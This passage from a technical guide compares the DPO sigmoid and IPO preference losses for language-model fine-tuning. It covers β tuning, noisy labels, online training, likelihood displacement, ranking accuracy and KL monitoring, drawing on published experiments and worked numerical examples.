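When γ = β, this is the ordinary sigmoid loss. Cho argues that two reference models can rank all responses the same way but differ in how extreme their probabilities are. For example, raising every probability to a power and rescaling changes the odds between two responses but not their order. If only the order matters, training should give about the same result with either reference, and adjusting γ makes that possible.

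In the running example, the log-probability gap between the two responses is 7 under the policy and 2 under the reference. At β = 0.1, the value inside the sigmoid is 0.5 with γ = 0.1, 0.7 with γ = 0 and 0.3 with γ = 0.2. If judges prefer the chosen response with probability p, the policy's best gap is:

logit(p)/β + (γ/β) · reference gap

For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the optimal log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 13.9 plus the reference gap in ordinary DPO, and 13.9 alone at γ = 0. The choice of γ matters most for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If the rejected response's log-probability is 20 higher than the chosen response's under the reference model, it is still 6.1 higher at ordinary DPO's optimum, while at γ = 0 the chosen response's is 13.9 higher.

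γ also determines which pairs dominate at the start of training. In ordinary DPO, all pairs start with equal weight. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0, a pair that the reference ranks wrongly by 10 starts at 0.73, and one that it ranks correctly by 10 starts at 0.27. At γ = 0.2 these two weights swap, so training concentrates on pairs that are already in the right order. Cho considers this a strange way to keep a policy close to its reference.

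The sigmoid loss starts with half its maximum gradient, so Cho's statement that ordinary DPO has almost nothing to learn at the start doesn't apply to it. The statement is true of the hinge version that Cho analyses, whose loss is zero when the two models agree. Setting γ to zero removes the reference from the loss, so nothing in the objective holds the policy near its starting point. SimPO does this and adds a constant target gap. Cho reports no experiments with intermediate values of γ, so a developer who wants to try them would have to add γ to the sweep as a third setting.

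## Choosing between the sigmoid and IPO losses

When researchers tune β separately for each loss, the sigmoid and IPO losses produce models of nearly equal quality. Larger gaps appear mostly in comparisons where researchers used the same β for both losses or did not explain how they chose it. Theory still predicts some differences when labels are wrong and when the policy generates its own pairs during training.

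### Comparisons that tuned β for each loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues spent about 651 GPU-days comparing eight preference losses. They used the standard DPO and IPO losses and summed log-probabilities for both, so differences in how they handle length do not distort the comparison. For chat, they fine-tuned three models on about 208,000 conversations, then trained them for one epoch on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries and two Qwen2.5 models on pairs of worked mathematics solutions.

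Each loss had its own grid of at least six values of β, starting at 0.001 for the sigmoid loss and at 0.0007 or lower for IPO. The researchers combined these with three or four learning rates and reported the best run:

| Task and model | Measure | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate on Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 19.1% |
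| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six benchmarks | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | Average of six benchmarks | 32.8% | 32.3% |

The summary win rates come from 500 comparisons, so each has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The Arena-Hard intervals extend 1.5 to 1.9 points on either side. The mathematics averages varied by about 0.3 points between random seeds, so DPO's half-point lead at 14 billion parameters suggests a small advantage at most. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the eight losses, at 24.5%.

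Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. DPO and IPO are both pairwise, so they depend only on the margin. Pointwise losses score the chosen and rejected responses separately, so they also respond when the log-ratios of both rise or fall together. On Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the four pointwise losses scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity on these shared shifts instead of on difficult pairs.

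The best values of β also test the conversion between the two losses:

| Task and model | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO | Ratio | IPO target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 100 |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 500 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 | 500 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 500 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 10 |
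| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 100 |

IPO needed the lower β every time. The geometric mean of the six ratios is 5.6, while the expansion around a margin of zero predicts a factor of four. Neighbouring β values in the grids were up to five times apart, so the two numbers agree about as well as such a sweep allows.

The very small β values help explain why the chat results are so close. In the 8-billion-parameter chat runs, the sigmoid gradient at a margin of 100 is still 85% of its starting size, and the IPO gradient is 80%. The two losses become clearly different only at margins of several hundred. An epoch of UltraFeedback lasts about 480 steps, and Kruzhilov's six-epoch runs on another dataset had mean margins of at most about 150. The chat models may therefore never have reached margins where the choice of loss matters.

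The mathematics runs on the 7-billion-parameter model are a better test. IPO's target margin in those runs is only 10, and at that margin the sigmoid loss with β = 0.1 still has 54% of its initial gradient. The two losses therefore favoured different policies, yet their average scores differed by only 0.2 points.

Tang and colleagues compared the losses throughout training instead of only at the end. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on a public summarisation dataset and used it to relabel the pairs and judge the results. For each of six losses, they trained small T5 models at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and two learning rates. They evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to step 20,000, measuring its win rate against a fixed, much stronger policy and its KL divergence.

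With every loss, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The peaks were about equally high and occurred at about the same KL divergence, but the squared loss peaked at a lower β. The KL divergence varied slightly more under the sigmoid loss than under most of the others.

Tang and colleagues also trained on the original human labels and had the language model PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries. Almost all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1. At β = 0.1, which was in the range where both losses performed well, the squared loss won 51% or 52% of the time against the sigmoid loss, depending on which was listed first. This margin is close to sampling error.

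### Comparisons with one β for both losses

Other experiments found clearer differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied over-optimisation, in which the policy's responses get worse as further training moves it away from the reference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each, with the same learning rate throughout, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

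Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses led to over-optimisation. With a low β, many models peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then declined. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all. IPO also generally ended with a lower KL divergence than the other losses at the same β, which they take as support for the argument behind IPO.

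The comparison at equal β is weaker support than it seems. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the IPO loss as (βΔ − 1)², which, near a margin of zero, constrains the policy about as much as a sigmoid loss with twice the β, so its KL divergence should be lower at equal β. If the IPO runs covered a lower range of KL divergence, there was also less opportunity for over-optimisation. Tang and colleagues tested a much wider range of β and found the same decline in performance at high KL divergence with the squared loss as with the others.

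Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with a curve that earlier researchers had used for ordinary RLHF:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from the fit, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Plotting each loss on such a curve compares them more fairly than matching their β, because the horizontal axis means the same thing for both.

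Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, used β = 0.1 for every method. They trained Mistral 7B on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs from three starting points: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on chat data, and a separate instruction-tuned model. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions:

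| Starting model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, IPO | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, IPO | TruthfulQA, DPO | TruthfulQA, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 36.0 | 19.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 30.6 | 31.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 44.8 | 41.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 38.1 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 68.2 | 67.0 |

Neither DPO nor IPO scored consistently higher on GSM8K and MT-Bench. On GSM8K, DPO scored 16 points higher than IPO when training started from the pretrained model, but 4.5 points lower when it started from the instruction-tuned one. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of ten, the instruction-tuned model reached 7.51 with DPO and 7.60 with IPO.

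Saeidi and colleagues used Hugging Face's TRL library, and it is also unclear whether their version averaged or summed log-probabilities for IPO. If it averaged them, the target was an average margin of 5 per token, which would hardly have restrained the policy. If it summed them, the target was a margin of 5 over the whole response, a much tighter constraint than the sigmoid loss imposes at the same β. Either way, the two losses did not constrain the policy equally.

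An arithmetic error in the paper also reverses the order of DPO and IPO on reasoning. For the chat-tuned starting model, the table lists DPO's average over seven benchmarks as 65.64, below IPO's 67.22. The seven DPO scores in the same row average 68.29, which puts DPO ahead.

A more recent result favours DPO. Yang and colleagues compared ten methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their paper on when DPO and RLHF are equivalent:

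| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 24.6% | 28.9% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 21.5% | 26.9% |

The Arena-Hard intervals overlap, but the difference of almost five points on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than any between the tuned runs above. Yang and colleagues do not say in their summary of the setup whether each loss had its own β, and they were evaluating a new method, with DPO and IPO as baselines. Baselines also vary a great deal between papers. Lee and colleagues list a length-adjusted win rate of 40.3% for DPO on a Llama 3 8B model, 15 points higher than in this comparison. Differences in data, training settings or judging could easily produce a five-point gap.

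Even a search over β can be unfair if both losses share the same grid. *Margin Adaptive DPO* chose the baselines' β from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and its method beat IPO by a wider margin than it beat DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best IPO results on the same kind of summaries with a β of 0.005, which is below that grid. If the *Margin Adaptive DPO* runs used summed log-probabilities, their IPO baseline may have been too tightly constrained.

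### Noisy labels and label smoothing

IPO's fixed target should help when a label is wrong, because the loss stops pushing after a limited distance. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed a way to get a similar limit from the sigmoid loss. It is the label smoothing described earlier, with an error probability of ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

A function reproduced in *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents can reimplement language-model research, offers the smoothed sigmoid loss and IPO as alternatives. Smoothing gives every pair a finite target margin of logit(1 − ε)/β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.12, this target is about 20, which is also the target of the standard IPO loss at β = 0.025. The factor-of-four rule matches the same two values of β.

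Smoothing limits the margin more gently than IPO does for pairs far from the target. At a margin of 50, the smoothed loss pulls the policy back with a gradient of 0.011, while an IPO loss scaled to start with the same gradient as ordinary DPO pulls it back with 0.075. The IPO gradient keeps growing with distance from the target. The smoothed gradient in that direction never exceeds βε, which is 0.012 here, so a pair with an extreme margin cannot dominate a batch.

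Applying the same smoothing to IPO adds nothing new. With a target margin of T, the smoothed IPO loss is:

(1 − ε)(Δ − T)² + ε(Δ + T)² = (Δ − (1 − 2ε)T)² + constant

This is an ordinary IPO loss with a smaller target. Setting ε = 0.1 has the same effect as raising β by a quarter.

Suppose now that a dataset contains many pairs so similar that the model cannot tell them apart, and that some share of their labels is wrong. The best margins in the direction of the correct answer are:

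| Share of wrong labels | Sigmoid, β = 0.1 | Smoothed sigmoid, β = 0.1, ε = 0.12 | IPO, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 19.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 9.8 | 12 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 6.3 | 8 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4 |

All three losses favour the correct answer as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. They differ most when the labels are consistent. Once 10% of the labels conflict, ordinary DPO has a finite optimum, and at 20% or more that optimum is close to IPO's. Smoothing then allows for the errors a second time, because the conflicting labels have already reduced the margin.

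If a pair has a wrong label and no similar pairs correct it, the ordinary sigmoid loss keeps pushing a neutral policy towards the wrong answer, while the smoothed loss and IPO stop at a margin of about 20 in that direction. But if other pairs have already trained the policy to prefer the right answer, the mislabelled pair has a negative margin. IPO's gradient keeps growing as that margin becomes more negative, whereas the sigmoid gradient levels off, so the wrong label has more influence under IPO.

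Tang and colleagues' two experiments indirectly test the effect of label noise. The 11-billion-parameter judge that relabelled the summaries should have been more consistent than the original human labellers. The losses performed about equally well with both sets of labels. However, the experiments also used different judges for evaluation, so they do not isolate the effect of noise. A controlled test would flip a known share of the labels, retune β for each loss and compare the results on clean pairs.

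### IPO with the policy's own samples

Online training gives IPO a property that it lacks with a fixed dataset. Suppose that at each step the policy generates two independent responses to a prompt, a judge chooses one, and the pair is new at every step. The gradient treats the sampled text as fixed. Expanding the IPO loss gives Δ² − Δ/β plus a constant, and each part then has a simple meaning:

- The average gradient of Δ² is four times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference.
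- The average gradient of Δ, measured from the judge's choice to the other response, is four times the gradient of P(π ≻ π′). This is the policy's win rate against π′, a frozen copy of itself.

Putting the parts together gives:

average gradient of the IPO loss = −(4/β) · ∇[P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Tang and colleagues derive the KL part, up to a constant factor, using the facts that the responses are independent and that ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. With a fixed dataset, the Δ² term restrains the policy only on responses in the data. Tang and colleagues construct an example in which reducing that term increases the KL divergence. In their language-model runs, the Δ² term and the KL divergence also stopped moving together once a small β had let the policy move far from the reference.

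A training step therefore improves the policy's win rate against its present self, minus the KL penalty. Training stops when no such improvement remains. At that point, the policy is its own best response, which is the Nash equilibrium that Calandriello and colleagues identified for online IPO. It satisfies:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π*)/β) / Z

The formula has the same form as the offline solution, with π* in place of the dataset's distribution μ.

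An earlier example shows why this matters. Judges prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.95. If the reference gives all three responses equal probability, the optimal policies are (rounded):

| Source of the pairs | Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, all responses equally common | IPO, β = 0.1 | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| Fixed dataset, all responses equally common | Sigmoid, β = 0.4 | 36% | 62% | 2% |
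| The policy's own samples | IPO, β = 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 6% |
| The policy's own samples | Sigmoid, β = 0.4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |

With the fixed dataset, B ranks above A because it has many wins over the weak response C. As an online policy learns to avoid C, those wins become rare, and A ranks above B. Changing the source of the pairs therefore reverses the ranking, while changing the loss alters each probability by at most about two percentage points.

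The sigmoid values use four times IPO's β because the conversion factor also applies online. When the margin is near zero, the average gradient of the sigmoid loss is −2β · ∇[P(π ≻ π′) − (β/4) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the online sigmoid loss has the same optimum as the offline loss with unlimited data. Otherwise, its optimum is close to the equilibrium when preferences are weak but generally differs from it when they are strong.

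The result for IPO does not apply to online recipes that keep only the best and worst of several samples. For it to apply, a developer has to choose two samples at random and label them, even though some pairs will contain nearly equal responses.

The experiments show an advantage for online data, but not for one loss over the other. In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues compared policies against a fixed opponent trained with online IPO and the 11-billion-parameter judge. This opponent won more than 80% of comparisons against even the best offline policies, whichever loss they used. However, it had direct access to the judge during training, and the comparison includes no policy trained online with the sigmoid loss. Lanchantin and colleagues got large gains from online training with the sigmoid loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their offline results may not carry over to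 online training.

### Repeated rounds

Many developers work between these two extremes by generating a batch of pairs with the current policy, training on it and repeating. They also have to decide whether to keep the original reference or replace it with the latest policy, which changes what β controls.

Suppose judges always prefer response A to response B. If the reference stays fixed, the IPO target stays at 1/(2β) however many rounds the developer runs. If the latest policy becomes the reference after each round, every round adds another 1/(2β) to the margin. At β = 0.1, the total margin is 5 after one round and 50 after ten. Ten rounds at β = 1 move the policy as far as one round at β = 0.1. The sigmoid loss also accumulates margin. If judges prefer A with probability p < 1, it adds logit(p)/β per round when training reaches the optimum. A β chosen for a single round can therefore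 be far too low when the reference is updated between rounds.

Cyclic preferences can stop the rounds from settling at all. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. The equilibrium is an equal mixture of the three if the original reference is uniform. In this example, the developer trains to the IPO optimum at β = 0.1 in each round and then uses the result as both the next reference and the source of new pairs:

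| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 38% | 19% | 43% |
| 2 | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| 3 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| 4 | 3% | 97% | 1% |
| 5 | 58% | 42% | under 0.01% |

The lead passes from A to C, then to B and back to A, with each response losing the lead to the one that beats it. Near the equal mixture, a larger β slows the growth of these swings but does not stop it. They grow by a factor of 2.5 per round at β = 0.1 and 1.03 at β = 1.

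If the developer keeps the original reference instead, the swings shrink when β is above about 0.23 and grow when it is below. This threshold is specific to the example, and it arises because the developer trains all the way to the optimum against an outdated opponent. Smaller updates with fresh samples at every step avoid the problem, at least near the equilibrium.

Real preferences may rarely form such strong cycles, but a developer can check for them by comparing each round's policy with several earlier ones, not just the previous one. A policy that beats its predecessor but loses to one from three rounds earlier may be cycling. Raising β, keeping the original reference or training for fewer steps per round should each reduce the swings.

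### Which loss suits which data

The sigmoid loss is more convenient for an ordinary offline dataset with one label per pair and about one epoch of training. Its published β values are easier to reuse because IPO implementations differ in scaling and length convention, and the tuned comparisons showed no clear drop in quality from using it. IPO is a reasonable alternative if the developer checks the form of the loss and searches lower values of β.

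The case for IPO is stronger when labels are consistent, especially over several epochs. Labels are often consistent when a single reward model labels every pair or when a program checks mathematics answers. The sigmoid loss then keeps increasing the margin between the preferred and rejected responses because there are no conflicting labels to limit it, while IPO has a finite target for the margin. Label smoothing limits the margin in a similar way for the sigmoid loss and keeps the gradient bounded.

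If several judges have labelled each pair, the sigmoid loss makes better use of the differences between strong preferences. Its best margin keeps growing as the judges approach full agreement, while IPO's barely changes. This helps if the extra agreement reflects a real difference in quality. With only a handful of judges, though, unanimous labels often occur by chance, and IPO is safer because its margin responds less to them.

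The choice also depends on how the pairs were built. IPO's sampling assumption fails for datasets that pair a strong model's responses with a weak model's. The derivation of the sigmoid loss does not need this assumption, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges well. The sigmoid loss is also safer when some pairs have extreme margins, for instance because one response is very long, since those pairs can dominate the gradient of an IPO batch.

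IPO is best supported by theory when the policy generates two independent responses per prompt and a judge compares them directly, especially when the judge's preferences do not fit a single ranking, because the equilibrium is well defined even if no response beats all the others.

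## Checking a trained model for changes the margin does not show

Both losses depend only on the difference between two log-ratios, measured on responses from a dataset. A policy can reach a low loss while both responses become less probable, or while the rejected response remains more probable than the chosen one. The text the policy generates can also change far more than you would expect from the dataset pairs. Neither the loss nor the margin shows any of this, so a developer has to log other quantities.

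### The same margin from different policies

In the running example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 5. Other combinations give the same margin:

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Chosen probability relative to the reference | Rejected probability relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 7.4 times | 0.05 times |
| +6 | +1 | 403 times | 2.7 times |
| −10 | −15 | 0.00005 times | 0.0000003 times |

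At β = 0.1 the sigmoid loss is 0.474 in every row and the IPO loss is zero. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out, multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. In the last row, both probabilities are about 0.000006 times what they were in the first. Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must have gained what these two lost, and neither loss depends on which ones.

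The change does show in the implicit rewards that many trainers log. In the last row, these rewards are −1.0 and −1.5 at β = 0.1.

Some decline is normal. If both responses come from the reference model, the average log-ratio over many new pairs equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), where the two models are in the reverse of their usual order. This average is never positive, so the chosen responses cannot gain more log-probability on average than the rejected ones lose. The limit does not apply to pairs that other models wrote.

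### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. They studied it in the simplest possible setting, in which each prompt contains a statement and the model answers with one token whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest average fall during training for some of the token pairs:

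| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

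A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but a shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. Such reversals tended to happen when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. IPO gave similar results, so its finite target does not prevent the problem.

The cause lies in how a language model computes probabilities. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". The difference is (1, −1), and adding it to the state changes the three scores by −1, −3 and +1. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. The margin has grown by 2, but "No" has lost probability and "Yes" is six times as likely as before. In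 this example "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving away from it also moves the state towards "Yes". (In a real model, training changes the token vectors too.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. They sum the model's internal states over the tokens of each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Pairs with a high score contributed most to the fall, and other similarity measures did not identify these pairs reliably.

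In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

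### When a falling likelihood does harm

A falling likelihood does not always mean worse answers. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six values of each loss's main coefficient. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

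The win probability did not rise steadily with the likelihood of the chosen responses. A curve with a single bend fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line. Larger gaps between the chosen and rejected likelihoods did not reliably raise the win probability either. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with a falling win probability after 1,000 steps, about half an epoch. A high likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one was associated with more varied output and better answers to new prompts.

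Shi and colleagues propose two signals for when the decline has gone too far. The first is the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Suppose only two tokens matter at some position in a chosen response, and the probability of the chosen token falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit as the alternative catches up, then drops back to 0.47 as the alternative takes over. The warning sign is therefore entropy that starts to fall while the likelihood of the chosen response is still falling.

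The other signal is the total probability of the ten most probable tokens. If it falls, the model is spreading probability over many unlikely tokens, and its answers can become random or switch language midway.

Both signals take little extra compute, because a forward pass on held-out chosen responses already produces the probabilities. They measure the model's predictions on text it did not generate, so a developer should also read samples of the model's own output.

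### Why the chosen response falls

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition for the chosen response to lose probability. Let g_c and g_r be the lengths of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. In a small step on one pair, the log-probabilities change in proportion to:

chosen: w_c · g_c² − w_r · ρ · g_c · g_r

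rejected: w_c · ρ · g_c · g_r − w_r · g_r²

The weights w_c and w_r come from the loss. The first term for the chosen response raises its probability directly. The second arises because lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of responses that resemble it.

DPO and IPO give both responses the same weight because each loss depends only on the margin. When the loss is raising the margin, the chosen response's log-probability therefore falls if g_c is smaller than ρ · g_r. For example, if g_c = 2, g_r = 3, ρ = 0.8 and both weights are 1, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and the rejected one by 4.8 − 9 = −4.2. The margin grows by 3.4, although both responses become less probable.

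β affects both weights equally. For a single pair it changes the speed of the movement but not its direction, so a higher β can only limit how far the chosen response falls.

Changing the balance between the weights does help. In the example, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if w_c/w_r lies between 1.2 and 1.875, a range Chen, Wu and colleagues call the disentanglement band. Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that w_c/w_r equals g_r/g_c, here 1.5, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. The chosen response then changes by +0.98 and the rejected one by −1.47, so the margin grows by 2.45 instead of 3.4.

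To save computation, the method estimates the gradient lengths from the last layer only and smooths them over time. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, training took about 11.4 hours instead of 11. The average score over six benchmarks was:

| Model | DPO | DPO with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 45.3 |

The large gain on Mistral comes mostly from recovering a failed run. Ordinary DPO scored 11.7% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions usually have ten options, and 22.7% on ARC, whose questions usually have four, so the model was doing about as well as guessing. Several other losses scored about 36 on the same model without any correction. The gain on Qwen is small compared with the sampling error of the individual benchmarks. These results suggest that reward calibration protects against collapse, but they don't show that it improves a run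 that is already working.

Chen, Wu and colleagues consider it sensible, but not always best, to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. This is consistent with the finding that a slight decline can help. If both responses become less likely, a developer should first check what the model now writes instead.

### A satisfied loss with the wrong ranking

Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one's. At β = 0.1 the IPO target is a margin of 5. When training reaches it, the loss is zero, but the rejected response still has a log-probability 3 higher. It was about 3,000 times as likely as the chosen response before training and is still about 20 times as likely afterwards.

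In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove the general result that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β), zero IPO loss guarantees the wrong ranking. In this example, β would have to be below 0.0625 for the target to reverse the order.

The sigmoid loss, by contrast, keeps increasing the same pair's margin past the point where the order reverses, provided the pair has one label and nothing else in the data conflicts with it. At β = 0.1 the order reverses when the pair's loss drops below −log σ(0.8) = 0.371. If judges disagree, the order reverses only when they prefer the chosen response more than 69% of the time. When they prefer it 80% of the time, the margin that minimises the loss is 13.9, which puts the chosen response ahead by 5.9. At 60% that margin is only 4.1, and the rejected response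 stays ahead by 3.9.

The required loss falls quickly as the reference's error grows:

| Reference's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response | Sigmoid loss at the reversal, β = 0.1 | Sigmoid gradient left at that point | IPO reverses the order only if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.371 | 62% | 0.0625 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 24% | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

In the IPO example, the pair is correct under reward accuracy because its margin is positive, but wrong under ranking accuracy because the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

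Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of a range of open models, and most of the preference-tuned ones scored below 60% on common datasets. DPO barely changed accuracy on Alpaca Farm, which has several human votes per pair. Tülu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1%, and Zephyr 7B from 41.5% to 42.1%. A policy at the exact DPO optimum would have ranked at least 90% of the pairs correctly at every β from 0.01 to 10.

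Length explains part of the low scores, because chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their total log-probabilities. With averaged log-probabilities, the two DPO models scored 53% and 54%. The test pairs may also differ from the models' training pairs.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training had mostly increased the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. The pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

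A model can rank responses it did not write well and still write badly, so high ranking accuracy is not a good goal in itself. During DPO training of the Pythia model, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. In the sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan, the β that gave the best rankings also produced degenerate text.

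Cho and colleagues also tested several weights for the reference term in the loss, from zero to twice the usual value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only when the weight was at least 1.25 times the usual value. This fits the training curves, because a stronger reference term keeps the policy in the region where the two measures agree.

Before training with IPO, a developer can compute the reference's gap for every pair and count how many gaps exceed the target. If many do, a lower β will let the loss correct more of those pairs, but it will also move all the others more. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest giving each pair its own target that depends on the reference's gap. A target of 13 for the pair above would leave the chosen response ahead by 5. They also recommend using a stronger reference model or new pairs from the current policy, which address the cause more directly.

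### KL divergence on the policy's own samples

For small margins, both losses restrain the policy by penalising the average of ½Δ² over dataset pairs. The gradient of this penalty is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence when the policy generates both responses, as in online IPO, but generally not when the pairs come from a fixed dataset.

Tang and colleagues constructed an artificial counterexample to show how much the penalty can differ from the KL divergence. The reference is a distribution with three peaks, the policy is the same distribution shifted sideways, and the data come from a distribution with three narrow peaks in other places. The KL divergence is zero only when the shift is zero, but the penalty has several local minima, some of them at large shifts. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle at one of these and leave the policy far from the reference.

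Tang and colleagues then trained summarisation models with the squared loss at values of β from 0.001 to 100 and tracked both quantities. In the range where the two moved together, the penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32. The researchers describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true of the absolute change, although both quantities grew about a hundredfold. A rise in the penalty that looks minor on a chart can therefore come with a rise in KL ten times as large.

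Missing responses make the problem worse, as in the example by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which the dataset lacks the third of three possible responses. Suppose the reference is uniform, judges always prefer the first response to the second and β = 0.5, so the target margin is 1. All of these policies have zero IPO loss:

| First response | Second response | Missing response | KL divergence |
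|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 23% | 14% | 0.19 |
| 49% | 18% | 33% | 0.07 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.99 |

If judges would always reject the missing response, the first policy is the true optimum. The third policy almost always writes the missing response, yet it has the same loss. The sigmoid loss is also the same for all three policies, because they have the same margin.

With only three responses, the last policy's change is easy to detect because both dataset responses have lost most of their probability. A language model can change without showing even that sign. The two responses in the running example have a combined probability below 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference, so the policy could change nearly everything else it writes without any visible effect on this pair. Such a change can be detected only by sampling from the policy, so a developer should generate responses to held-out prompts at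 regular intervals, compute each one's log-ratio and record the average.

### A stronger penalty for poorly covered responses

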